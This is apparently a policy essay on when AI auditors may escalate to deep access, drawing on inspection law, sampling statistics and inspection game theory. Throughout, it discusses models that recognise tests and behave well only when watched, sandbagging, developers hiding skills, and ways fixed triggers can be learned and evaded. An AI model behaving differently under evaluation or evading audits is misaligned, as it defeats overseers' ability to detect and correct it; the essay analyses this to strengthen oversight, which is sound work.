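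The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have since accepted, gives the IAEA "complementary access" without a vote, usually with 24 hours' notice. At nuclear sites, the IAEA can choose places selectively to check that nothing is undeclared. At other declared locations, it needs a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it, and must normally let the state explain first. These grounds roughly match the two routes to a warrant in *Barlow's*, a neutral selection or a specific reason.

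A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so 11 members can ensure that one goes ahead by abstaining. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, requires at least 30 votes in favor from its own 51-member Executive Council for an on-site inspection, so 22 abstentions are enough to block one. That Council has 96 hours to decide.

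The test-ban treaty therefore protects states better against baseless demands, but an accused state can avoid inspection if enough of its allies abstain. The chemical weapons rule protects better against delay. To discourage abuse, the chemical weapons Council can consider charging a state part of the costs if its request was abusive. The inspected state may also cover equipment and log off computers under "managed access" rules, which let it protect secrets unrelated to the inspection.

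An AI scheme would have to make the same choice for its authorizer. A cautious or absent panel member delays the auditor if the panel has to approve every request, but delays the developer's defence if access goes ahead unless the panel objects. In the imagined audit, the release is six weeks away, so a panel that took a month to meet would in effect have decided for the developer.

### Europe's two routes

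The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides two paths to deeper access. Article 74(13) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. National authorities may see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The rule resembles the US rule on tax software and spares companies unnecessary exposure.

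The rule has a gap for models that recognise tests. If such a model passes, the authority has no obvious reason to call the tests insufficient. It could argue that tests are insufficient when it can't trust their results. That argument seems sound to me in principle, but it would need to survive a challenge, and the Act would be clearer if it said so.

Articles 90 to 92 cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. A scientific panel of independent experts may alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then request documents and information from the provider under Article 91. If the information is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92,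 after consulting a board of national representatives.

The Commission doesn't always have to follow these steps in order. Article 92 also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert, even if no request for information has failed first. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts on the panel can start the process, but only the Commission can order access to the model. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to later implementing rules.

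| Rule | Trigger | Standard of proof | Authorizer | Default | Scope limits | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA workplace inspection | Evidence of a violation, or a neutral plan | Administrative probable cause | Judge, if the owner refuses entry | No entry without consent or a warrant | Places and purposes in the warrant | Owner can insist on a warrant |
| IRS income estimates (7602(e)) | Signs of unreported income | Reasonable indication | IRS | IRS can't use the method | Applies only to these methods | Taxpayer can make the IRS go to court for records |
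| IRS church examination (7611) | Doubt about exemption or unpaid tax | Reasonable belief, with facts in writing | Senior Treasury official | Records stay closed | Necessary records; normally two years | Meeting beforehand; court can pause enforcement |
| IRS source code demand (7612) | Return that the IRS can't otherwise check | Need outweighs risk to trade secrets | IRS, then a judge if contested | Code stays closed | Named portion, named readers | Court hearing |
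| IAEA special inspection | Inadequate information | The agency's judgment | IAEA and the state; Board in a dispute | No wider access until the state agrees or the Board acts | Places and information needed for the agency's task | Consultation, Board, arbitration |
| IAEA complementary access | Selective check, or a question or inconsistency | None for selective checks; otherwise an unresolved question | IAEA | Access on short notice | Managed access | State can usually explain first |
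| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Another state's concern about a breach | Request must give its grounds; no fixed standard | Requesting state, unless the Council blocks it | Goes ahead | Agreed perimeter, managed access | Can protect secrets but not refuse |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Suspected nuclear explosion | Technical evidence | Council, by 30 of 51 votes | No inspection | At most 1,000 square kilometres, managed access | State can explain before the vote |
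| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Other checks exhausted or insufficient | Necessity, in a reasoned request | National authority | Code stays closed | High-risk systems; confidentiality | National appeal procedures |
| AI Act, Articles 90 to 92 | Insufficient information, or systemic risk | Reason to suspect, for an alert | AI Office, after consulting the board | No evaluation | The model concerned; stated purpose | EU courts |

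### Who should authorize a deep audit

An AI law could let the auditor, the developer, a regulator, an independent panel or a judge decide whether an audit may go deeper. Each of the rules above relies on the equivalent of at least one of these, and several rely on two.

Auditors who can escalate on their own can act quickly and ask for logs before anyone deletes them. They have also just read the transcripts, so they are well placed to tell a strange result from a broken test. The IAEA has something like this power under the Additional Protocol. But deep audits cost more than routine ones, so a firm that sells both makes more money when it finds a reason to escalate. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has the opposite incentive and may never escalate. In *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected to leaving a tenant "subject to the discretion of the official in the field", and a developer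 could make the same complaint if auditors used a vague suspicion to browse its training methods.

Developer consent is a sensible first step, but somebody else needs the power to overrule a refusal. Ordinary inspections often rely on consent, and the majority in *Barlow's* expected most owners to admit OSHA without a warrant. A willing developer can grant access the same day, knows where the relevant records are, and has little reason to fear abuse by an auditor it invited. But a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse, and one facing a release date may refuse just to save time. For much the same reason, neither the inspected state nor the accuser votes on a challenge inspection.

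A regulator can compel access, compare several companies and answer to the public for its choices. It can also apply a neutral plan across the industry, which no auditor hired by a single company can do. The Minnesota court's argument for political accountability applies here, because opening a company's secrets to prevent a possible public harm is partly a political judgment. But regulators have few staff who understand model internals, and they may depend on the companies for information and future jobs. They can also be too hostile, and a government could use repeated deep audits to punish a company it dislikes. The church rules suggest remedies, such as written reasons and a limit on repeat inquiries, although an AI audit couldn't wait 30 days.

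An independent panel could combine expertise with distance from both sides. Its members could judge whether a fall in a test score was alarming and whether an auditor needed three months of training records or only three weeks. But they are the hardest authorizers to find, because independent experts are scarce. Panels can also be slow to convene, and members who decide as a group may each feel less responsible for a bad decision. A scheme could reduce some of these problems by keeping a standing list of members, drawing three by lot for each request and giving them perhaps 72 hours, after which access goes ahead unless they have voted against it. California's planned registry of auditors might help to fill such a list, provided that nobody rules on a competitor's request.

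Judges are the least likely to be captured by either side. They can order access, punish disobedience, seal trade secrets and issue a warrant without warning the developer. But most know little about machine learning. Checking only whether a neutral plan covers the company takes little technical knowledge, but this is the thin review that Stevens criticised. To decide whether a drop in a score probably reflects sandbagging, a judge would have to rely on each side's experts. Litigation can also outlast a model. OSHA got its first order to inspect Barlow's in December 1975, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978. That case raised a new constitutional question, and most warrants take far less time, but the first contested AI audits would raise new questions too.

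I think who decides should depend on how much the access exposes. Auditors should be able to run more black-box tests and order developers to preserve logs without asking anyone. For access to fine-tuning, activations and training records, a panel with a short deadline seems better than the auditor or the developer, and the regulator should be able to enforce the panel's decision. A judge would decide only if the developer still refused, which is when the Supreme Court in *Camara* expected housing inspectors to seek a warrant. The law would also have to say whether access continues during an appeal, since a developer could otherwise block access just by appealing.

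The weakest part of this proposal is the default in favour of access. It suits a trigger that rarely gives false alarms. If most alarms are false, the default would give auditors access to the secrets of many harmless developers, and a panel with three days to decide might be too rushed to prevent this.

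## The statistics of a trigger

Even decent tests can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose auditors put 200 models through the routine tier, and 10 have a real problem. The tests catch 80 percent of the problems and raise a false alarm on 10 percent of the clean models. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones for AI audits. The auditors escalate 8 of the 10 problem models, along with 19 of the 190 clean ones. Only 8 of the 27 deep audits find anything, and 2 problem models pass.

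Now suppose that the models recognise the tests and behave well during them, so that the catch rate falls to 40 percent.

| | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Problem models escalated | 8 | 4 |
| Clean models escalated | 19 | 19 |
| All escalations | 27 | 23 |
| Share of escalations justified | 30% | 17% |
| Problem models missed | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that a model has a problem after passing | 1.2% | 3.4% |

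If models often recognize the tests, escalations fall from 27 to 23, so a regulator who only counted escalations might think the industry had become safer. A pass is also weaker evidence that a model has no problem. Each model has a 5 percent chance of having a problem before testing. A pass cuts that to 1.2 percent if the tests work well, but only to 3.4 percent if models often recognize them.

Random deep audits help a little. If the regulator randomly picks 10 percent of the 177 models that passed, auditors do about 18 more deep audits and find 0.6 of the 6 missed problems on average. They find none slightly more than half the time. But random audits are the only ones here that let the regulator estimate how many problems the routine tests miss. One problem among 18 randomly chosen models would suggest about 10 among all 177, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from almost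 none to nearly 50.

This gets worse when problems are rarer. If only 1 model in 200 had a problem, tests with the same 80 percent catch rate would raise about 25 false alarms for every real one, and only one deep audit in 26 would find a problem.

### Many tests and many looks

The 10 percent false alarm rate is for the whole routine tier, which may contain dozens of tests. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a clean model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a rule that escalates on any bad result would still send many clean models to the deep tier.

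The ten-point rule in the imagined audit can raise false alarms. Suppose the old and new models are equally good at hacking, and each solves 44 percent of exercises on average. On 200 exercises, the new model would score more than ten points lower by chance about 2 percent of the time, if the results are independent. On 50 exercises, this would happen about 13 percent of the time. Even with 200 exercises per skill, a regulator who applied the rule to 20 skills would get a false alarm for about one clean model in three.

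The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests may raise a false alarm only 0.25 percent of the time. The correction works even if the tests overlap, but it makes each one less sensitive. If scores follow a bell curve, a test that caught a problem 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent threshold would catch it only about 38 percent of the time at the stricter one. In this example, the correction reduces detection about as much as the test-aware models did.

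A regulator could instead escalate only if at least three of the 20 tests give a bad result, which happens by chance about 8 percent of the time. This rule suits problems that show up in many places, such as a general tendency to deceive. It works poorly for a model with a single dangerous skill, because only one or two tests may cover that skill.

Checking a test's results repeatedly also produces false alarms. An auditor who plans 500 runs, checks the results after every 100, and escalates the first time they cross the 5 percent threshold has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who never stops checking is certain to see a false alarm eventually. Software that monitors an API every day, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would have this problem unless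 its thresholds accounted for the repeated checks.

A developer can also rerun a test until a bad model passes. If the test catches the model 80 percent of the time, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one run and a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent runs. Auditors therefore need to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method that stays valid however often they check the results.

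### Sampling in two steps

Factories had to decide when to look more closely long before AI auditors did. Checking every part in a shipment of 1,000 is too expensive, so the buyer checks a sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch, called a lot. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares two ways to do this. Under a single-sample plan, the buyer checks 134 parts and accepts the lot if at most 3 are defective. The buyer then accepts about 97 percent of lots in which 1 percent of parts are defective, and 8 percent of lots in which 5 percent are.

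Double sampling gets nearly the same protection with less work:

1. The inspector checks 88 parts.
2. If 0 or 1 are defective, the buyer accepts the lot. If 4 or more are, the buyer rejects it.
3. If 2 or 3 are defective, the inspector checks another 88 and the buyer accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most 4 defective parts in total.

For lots with 1 percent defective parts, double sampling reduces the average number of parts checked from 134 to about 106. The saving comes from lots that are clearly good or clearly bad. An unclear lot requires checking 176 parts, and the textbook warns that double sampling is impractical when each test takes days. Some plans require fewer extra checks for unclear lots. A US rule on inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows either one sample of 500 or a first sample of 228 that may grow to 516.

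In double sampling, inspectors take a second sample only when the first gives an unclear result. A clearly bad lot goes straight back to the supplier. An AI scheme could likewise hold back a model that plainly fails until the developer has fixed it, and save deep audits for results that auditors can't interpret, such as the unexplained drop in the imagined audit. But a second sample of parts provides more of the same kind of evidence, which only reduces the effect of chance. If a model recognises the tests, another 200 exercises will be as misleading as the first 200, so the deep tier has to bring in a different kind of evidence.

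Some factories inspect every part in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. The textbook formula for the average number of parts checked is n + (1 − Pₐ)(N − n), where n is the sample size, N the lot size and Pₐ the chance of acceptance. This has the same form as R + pD, the cost of tiered audits. With lots of 2,000, samples of 50 and at most 2 defects allowed, the average share of outgoing parts that are defective stays below about 2.7 percent, however bad the incoming lots are. The limit holds because worse lots fail the sample more often and then get a full inspection. If more capable models are also better at recognising tests, the most dangerous ones may fail routine checks less often, in which case there would be no such limit.

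### Letting a record set the level of inspection

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules, currently in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), that change the level of inspection according to a supplier's recent record. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection becomes tighter if 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail. It returns to normal after 5 batches in a row pass, but stops if 5 batches fail under tightened inspection, leaving the supplier to fix its process. A supplier with a long good record gets reduced inspection until a batch fails. The 2026 edition also lets suppliers with a very good record have some batches skipped at random.

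Tightened inspection usually means a stricter pass mark. The container rule allows 3 defects in a sample of 500 under normal inspection but only 2 under tightened inspection, for the same target quality.

For AI, a rule like this could start a developer's next audits in the deep tier if two of its last five models had set off a trigger. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a developer whose models are all clean would have about an 8 percent chance of meeting that condition over five audits. If all of a developer's models hide a problem and the tests catch only 40 percent of them, the chance would be 66 percent. Keeping a record therefore makes up for much of the weakness of a single test. It helps less if a developer's models all evade tests in the same way, because the five results are then hardly independent.

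### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a testing method that needs no fixed sample size. The tester compares two possibilities, keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours one over the other, and stops when the score is high or low enough.

Suppose a harmless model misbehaves in 5 percent of staged scenes and a worrying one in 20 percent. The score starts at 1. Each time the model misbehaves, the auditor multiplies the score by 4, because misbehavior is four times as likely from the worrying model (20/5). Each time it behaves well, the auditor multiplies by 0.84 (80/95). If the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of a miss, Wald's formulas set the upper limit at 18 (0.90/0.05) and the lower limit at about 0.105 (0.10/0.95). The auditor escalates if the score reaches the upper limit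 and stops if it reaches the lower one.

Three bad scenes in a row raise the score to 64 and open the deep tier. Fourteen good scenes in a row end the audit. The test takes a little over 20 scenes on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 38. The method suits staged scenes that are expensive to build and grade. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) includes standard sequential plans for factories.

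The auditor has to choose the two rates beforehand, and a model that misbehaves in 10 percent of scenes falls awkwardly between them. Good behaviour also counts in the model's favour even if it is faked, so fourteen good scenes would end the audit of a model that had recognised all fourteen as tests.

### Counting every ballot unless the sample is convincing

Election officials can reverse the burden of proof with a risk-limiting audit, which *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines as one with a large chance, set in advance, of catching and correcting a wrong outcome. After an election, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. If the sample doesn't give strong evidence that the reported winner won, they count every ballot by hand. A wrong result can stand only if the sample happens to support it convincingly,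 and the risk limit caps the chance of that.

Wald's method works here too. In a race between two candidates where the reported winner has 60 percent, the auditor multiplies the score by 1.2 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.8 for each ballot for the loser, and stops when the score reaches 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent. If the reported result is right, this takes about 150 ballots on average. With 55 percent it takes about 600, and with 51 percent about 15,000. Close races therefore get more scrutiny automatically, without anyone having to decide whether they are suspicious.

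Combining several samples can raise an audit's total risk. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) considers an audit that splits the ballots into two groups and samples each one separately. If each group has a risk limit of 5 percent and the outcome is wrong, the chance of a full count in both groups is at least 0.95 × 0.95, so the limit for the whole election could be as high as 9.75 percent. An AI audit could lose protection in the same way if one team examined a public product, another examined internal tools, and a full examination required both teams to escalate.

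An AI version would assume a model is dangerous and open the deep tier unless the routine tests gave strong evidence against this. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 100 runs, an auditor needs about 300 runs without any misbehaviour. For less than once in 10,000 runs, the auditor needs about 30,000. The 200 hacking exercises in the imagined audit could not rule out a problem that appears once in 1,000 attempts, so a strict version of this rule would escalate nearly every model.

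Elections also have two advantages that AI audits lack. A ballot doesn't change when somebody looks at it, and a full hand count settles the outcome by definition if the paper record is complete, whereas a deep audit can still miss a problem.

### Following leads without losing the guarantee

All of these methods work best when the auditor decides beforehand which cases to draw. Instead, auditors who look for flaws follow up odd results and concentrate on weak spots. This finds more problems but invalidates ordinary statistics, because an auditor who searches long enough will find some cluster of bad answers by chance. Zhou and colleagues designed a method for such searches that stays valid however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the auditor stops.

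Here a failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use, such as 5 percent, and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. The auditor runs two tests at once. The first tests the claim that the system has no failure mode, and if the auditor rejects that claim, they have found one. The second tests the claim that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and if the auditor rejects that claim, the system has passed this particular audit.

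Zhou and colleagues treat each test as a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent correct answers, and the auditor bets that the system gets only 70 percent right on the group under suspicion. The auditor starts with $1, doubles it after each wrong answer, and multiplies it by 0.82 after each right one. If the system really gets 85 percent right, the money doesn't grow on average, since 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 is 1 (apart from rounding). The chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate. If that rate is 5 percent, the auditor stops at $20. Five wrong answers in a row would be enough. If the system gets only 40 percent right on the group, the auditor needs about ten cases.

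Statisticians call the running total an e-process. The limit applies no matter when the money reaches $20, so the auditor can check after every answer and switch to another group at any time. Brundage and colleagues want both registered tests and free exploration, and this method lets an auditor explore without exceeding the false alarm rate the regulator approved.

Declaring a pass is harder than declaring a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used all m cases, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might find something with the next case. The second test, for a pass, therefore starts only after the m cases are used. Pass and failure can't both be true, so running both tests doesn't raise the overall error rate.

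In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. They ran every method 100 times on each version of the system. An imaginary auditor who knew the weak spot in advance could detect it after 15 to 25 questions. Among auditors who had to find it, those who adapted did far better than those who followed a fixed plan. The best method adjusted both the size of its bets and its estimate of when the auditor had begun to find real failures. No method reported a failure in the version that had none.

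The fixed plans often passed the flawed systems. This was statistically correct, because those audits had found nothing, but a reader could easily mistake a pass for proof that the system was sound. Better auditors also needed more questions before they could pass a sound system, so a quick pass may mean that the audit was weak.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall but only 58 percent of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories, yet it concentrated on those where the system did poorly. It usually needed fewer notes than the alternatives, except an auditor who already knew where the system was weak.

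These results are promising for an adaptive routine tier, but neither experiment involved a system that behaved differently when it noticed a test. Both also looked only for failures on at least 5 percent of inputs, and a model that helps build a weapon once in 100,000 conversations fails far less often than that. A regulator could lower the minimum share, but the auditor would need a larger budget. Zhou and colleagues caution that if an auditor's own test cases don't resemble real use, a failure may belong to a smaller group than the auditor thinks, and a pass applies only to the kind of case the auditor wrote.

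### Sampling the developer's own work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies random sampling to the people who build models. AI now writes most of the new code at several large developers, so staff may approve work they don't understand. In a comprehension audit, an outside auditor picks a piece of research or engineering and asks the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on that work until they fix the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

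Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25 percent of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits in a quarter give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or slightly under 1 percent. This assumes that failures are independent and, implicitly, that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If staff persuade auditors to pass 60 percent of failing work, only 10 percent of audits fail, and the chance of finding at least one failure falls to 83 percent.

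One failure is a weak trigger if auditors sometimes fail staff who do understand their work. At a 5 percent error rate, 17 audits of a company whose staff all understand their work would produce at least one failure 58 percent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues limit the damage from such errors by allowing appeals and by having a first failure lead to closer scrutiny rather than a general suspension.

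### What silence should mean

In most AI audit designs where a finding triggers deeper access, the audit ends if routine checks find nothing. Election auditors instead continue if they lack strong evidence that the reported result is correct. Statistical methods differ in whether they stop or continue by default, and in which error they control from the start.

| Method | What happens when the evidence is unclear | Which error it limits in advance |
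|---|---|---|
| Double sampling | Second sample | Both, at two chosen defect rates |
| ISO switching rules | Inspection stays at its current level | Mainly long-run poor quality |
| Wald's test | More tests | Both |
| Risk-limiting audit | Full count | Misses |
| Adaptive audit | More tests until the money runs out or a limit is reached | False alarms, and false passes of that audit |
| Comprehension audit | Staff answer more questions | Misses of common failures |

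The argument for escalating when routine tests find no problem but don't show that a model is safe is that the people who want to release it should have to show that it is. The objection is mostly practical, because almost no model could meet a strict standard with a few hundred tests. Suppose that in the 200-audit example the regulator loosens the trigger until it catches 95 percent of problems but also escalates 40 percent of clean models. Auditors would then do about 86 deep audits, or 43 percent of the total. At the higher estimates of what a routine audit costs, tiered audits would no longer save money.

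When routine checks find no problem, the next step should probably depend on why. If a developer withholds logs or its staff don't turn up for interviews, the auditor has learned nothing and should escalate. Bodkin and colleagues have a similar rule, which pauses work until the delayed audit meeting takes place. If the test results are unclear, the auditor could keep testing until a deadline well before release, then escalate if the doubt remains. If the model clearly passes, the audit could end, though the model could still be selected for a random deep audit. But a clear pass should count for less when transcripts show that the model discussed being tested, as the table for the 200 audits illustrates.

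### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

The textbook on sampling gives conventional error rates of 5 percent for rejecting a good lot and 10 percent for accepting a bad one. These rates protect the supplier more than the buyer, which is reasonable for products like bolts. The same textbook advises buyers to accept less risk if defects are costly, and for AI a missed problem could do far more harm than a delayed release.

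The 200 audits allow a rough comparison of the cost of finding each problem. If a deep audit costs $1 million, the low estimate from Brundage and colleagues, the original trigger costs about $3.4 million for each problem it finds (27 audits for 8 problems). With test-aware models, it costs $5.75 million. Randomly auditing the models that passed costs about $30 million for each problem found. These figures assume that a deep audit always recognises a problem.

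If the regulator thinks an undetected problem does $100 million of harm, all three are worth the money. At $10 million, random audits aren't worth it for detection alone, though they also show how many problems the trigger misses and make evading it riskier for a developer. The looser trigger finds only 1.5 more problems than the original, for about 58 more deep audits, so each additional problem costs nearly $40 million even though the average cost per problem is much lower. A regulator should therefore set the threshold by the cost of finding one more problem, not by the average.

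These figures leave out the risk to the developer's secrets, and nobody has a good estimate of the harm from a miss. A regulator who wrote down even a rough estimate of how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss would at least have to defend it. Choosing a threshold such as ten points involves the same judgment but leaves it unstated. The hit rates that tax and drug regulators have measured could help check such rough estimates.

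### When there are only a few developers

Every number in the 200-audit example would be hard to obtain. If six frontier developers each released four major models a year, reaching 200 audits would take more than eight years, and the last models would have little in common with the first. At a 5 percent rate of real problems, no model would have one in nearly a third of years.

Even after all 200 audits, auditors would know little about how well their trigger works. If the tests had caught 8 of 10 real problems, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Auditors would know there had been 10 problems only if they had examined every model in depth, including those that passed. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because clean models are more common, but the right threshold may change from one generation of models to the next.

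The ISO rules fail for a related reason. They apply to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and ISO treats a different process as a separate series. A developer that changes its training method between models may never build up a series. The previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), strongly advised anyone inspecting an isolated lot to work out how much protection the plan gives.

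Sampling also saves little when there are few things to sample. Under the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a table for property inspections, inspectors check every item in a lot of 18 or fewer, and 18 items in a lot of 19 to 50. By this standard, a regulator with six frontier developers should examine all of them closely.

Tiers can still be useful. A regulator could give every frontier developer a deep audit at regular intervals and use sampling inside each company, as comprehension audits already do. Each company has thousands of transcripts, code changes, training runs and internal tools, which is enough for the methods above. But failures within one company are probably related, since the same habits or model may have caused them. An auditor who checks seventeen pieces of work by one careless team therefore learns less about the company than the table suggests.

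Auditors could also make up for the lack of real cases by planting problems. They could train copies of a model to hide a skill, mix these with ordinary copies, and count how many of the altered copies the routine tier catches. With about 60 planted cases, they could measure a catch rate of 80 percent to within ten percentage points. This would be faster than waiting for 60 real problems, but the result would apply only to the kinds of problem that auditors had thought to plant.

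## Game theory of random and triggered deep audits

In the statistical examples, the auditors' actions had no effect on which of the 200 models had problems, but real developers can respond to the audit rules. A company that knows how often auditors look deeper, and what prompts them to, can work out whether cutting a corner would be worth the risk.

Inspection games are mathematical models of situations in which an inspector who can't check everything faces someone with a reason to break the rules. According to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), they began with arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and have since spread to other fields where inspection is mandatory.

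### A trigger that violators can learn to avoid

Suppose a developer can skip a required safeguard before a release. It gains b if nobody finds out, loses p if auditors do, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of detection is q, its average payoff from skipping the safeguard is (1 − q)b − qp, which falls to zero when q reaches b/(b + p). With b = 2 and p = 8, auditors need to catch 20 percent of violators to remove the expected gain from violating.

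Assume for now that a deep audit always finds a violation. The regulator could then audit 20 percent of all models by lot. If it also has routine tests, it can achieve the same deterrence with less trouble for honest developers. Suppose the trigger fires for half of violators and for 10 percent of compliant developers. Each policy in the table catches 20 percent of violators:

| Policy | Triggered cases audited | Other cases audited | Compliant developers audited | Violators caught | Violators caught if they never set off the trigger | Average gain from violating in that case |
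|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 40% | None | 4% | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| Mixed | 30% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Random only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Under the mixed policy, for example, auditors catch 15 percent of violators through triggered audits (0.5 × 30 percent) and another 5 percent through random audits (0.5 × 10 percent). Trigger-only audits are the most efficient because violators set off the trigger five times as often as compliant developers.

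The last two columns show what happens when violators learn to pass the fixed tests. The trigger-only policy then catches nobody, while the mixed policy still catches 10 percent, which is below the 20 percent needed to deter violations. The random audits do halve the reward for learning to pass, from 2 to 1. If the effort and risk of evading the tests amount to 1.5 for a developer, the mixed policy deters evasion and the trigger-only policy doesn't. If evasion takes no effort or risk, deterrence requires a random audit rate of 20 percent, and the trigger no longer saves anything.

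A policy with no random audits gives no protection against a violator who can silence the trigger, whatever b and p are. But if violators can't evade the trigger, the mixed policy audits three times as many compliant developers for the same deterrence. The 10 percent rate is arbitrary, because the right rate depends on how hard evasion is, which nobody has measured for AI audits.

If six developers each release four major models a year and all comply, the trigger-only policy requires about one deep audit a year, the mixed policy about three and the random policy about five. At the earlier low estimate of $1 million per deep audit, the random policy costs the whole industry about $4 million a year more than the trigger-only policy. Even for an industry this small, the extra cost is a poor reason to rely on the trigger alone.

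Some recent work on AI also argues for combining random and triggered audits. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random sampling to audits that start when a monitoring threshold is crossed, because AI agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Fines would be useless here because the violators are the AI agents themselves, but the argument about evasion still applies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a game between a solver, which does a task, and an auditor, which checks it. Its design includes hidden random reviews of work the auditor did not flag, to help find errors the auditor missed.

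### Checking the reassuring results

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who funds a firm whose profits only the firm can see, unless the investor pays to check them. If the investor must follow a fixed rule for when to check, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The firm repays a set amount, and the investor checks its profits only if it says it can't pay. The investor checks low reports because a firm gains by faking them.

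An AI developer gains by reporting that its model lacks a dangerous skill, so by Townsend's logic auditors should verify reassuring results. A trigger that fires only on alarming scores checks claims that nobody has much reason to fake. The trigger in the imagined audit, an unexplained fall in the hacking score, came closer to checking the right results. But most models will produce reassuring results, and a deep audit of every one would eliminate the tiers. Auditors could instead choose at random which of these models to audit deeply. Townsend found that random verification can do better than his own fixed rule.

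Violators can also stay just under a published cutoff. If a score drop of more than ten points triggers a deep audit, a company hiding a skill will aim for a drop of nine. The regulator could instead raise the odds gradually, auditing perhaps 10 percent of models whose scores haven't dropped, 30 percent of those with a five-point drop and 60 percent of those with a ten-point drop. Each further point a developer hid would then increase its risk of an audit. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) reach a related result in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*. In their model, a funder divides a good among people who all want as much as possible, but can audit only some of them. The best scheme they find combines a cutoff with targeted random audits.

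### Keeping a promise to audit

If an audit policy deters every violation, neither random nor triggered deep audits will find any, and the regulator will have to justify their cost to its budget office. If the regulator responds by cutting the audits, violating the rules becomes worthwhile again.

Suppose a deep audit costs the regulator 1, and a violation that it misses does harm worth 10. A regulator that decides afresh each time will audit only if it thinks at least 10 percent of developers are violating, because at that rate the expected harm from skipping an audit, 0.1 × 10, equals the cost of the audit. Developers comply only if they expect at least a 20 percent chance of an audit. In equilibrium, 10 percent of developers violate and the regulator audits 20 percent of models. Audits and missed violations together cost the regulator an average of 1 per model.

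Raising the fine doesn't help this regulator. If the fine p rises from 8 to 18, the audit rate needed to deter a violation falls to 10 percent, and the regulator audits less. The share of developers who violate stays at 10 percent, because it depends only on the regulator's costs. Inspection game theorists call this pattern the "paradox of penalties", and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* finds it in its solver and auditor too.

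The paradox disappears if the regulator can commit to an audit rate. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce its odds of inspecting in advance. The inspected party has already promised to obey, so it can't openly threaten to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who commits to the right odds then faces no violations as long as inspections remain. With the numbers above, a regulator committed to a rate just over 20 percent pays about 0.2 per model instead of 1. A higher fine then helps too, because it lets the regulator commit to fewer audits.

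Both results depend on developers believing the announcement. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place, with a probability the other side can verify. An AI regulator could hold a public draw for each release and report every year how many of the drawn audits took place. It would also have to avoid judging the programme by how many problems it finds, because finding few could mean either that random audits are useless or that they are deterring violations.

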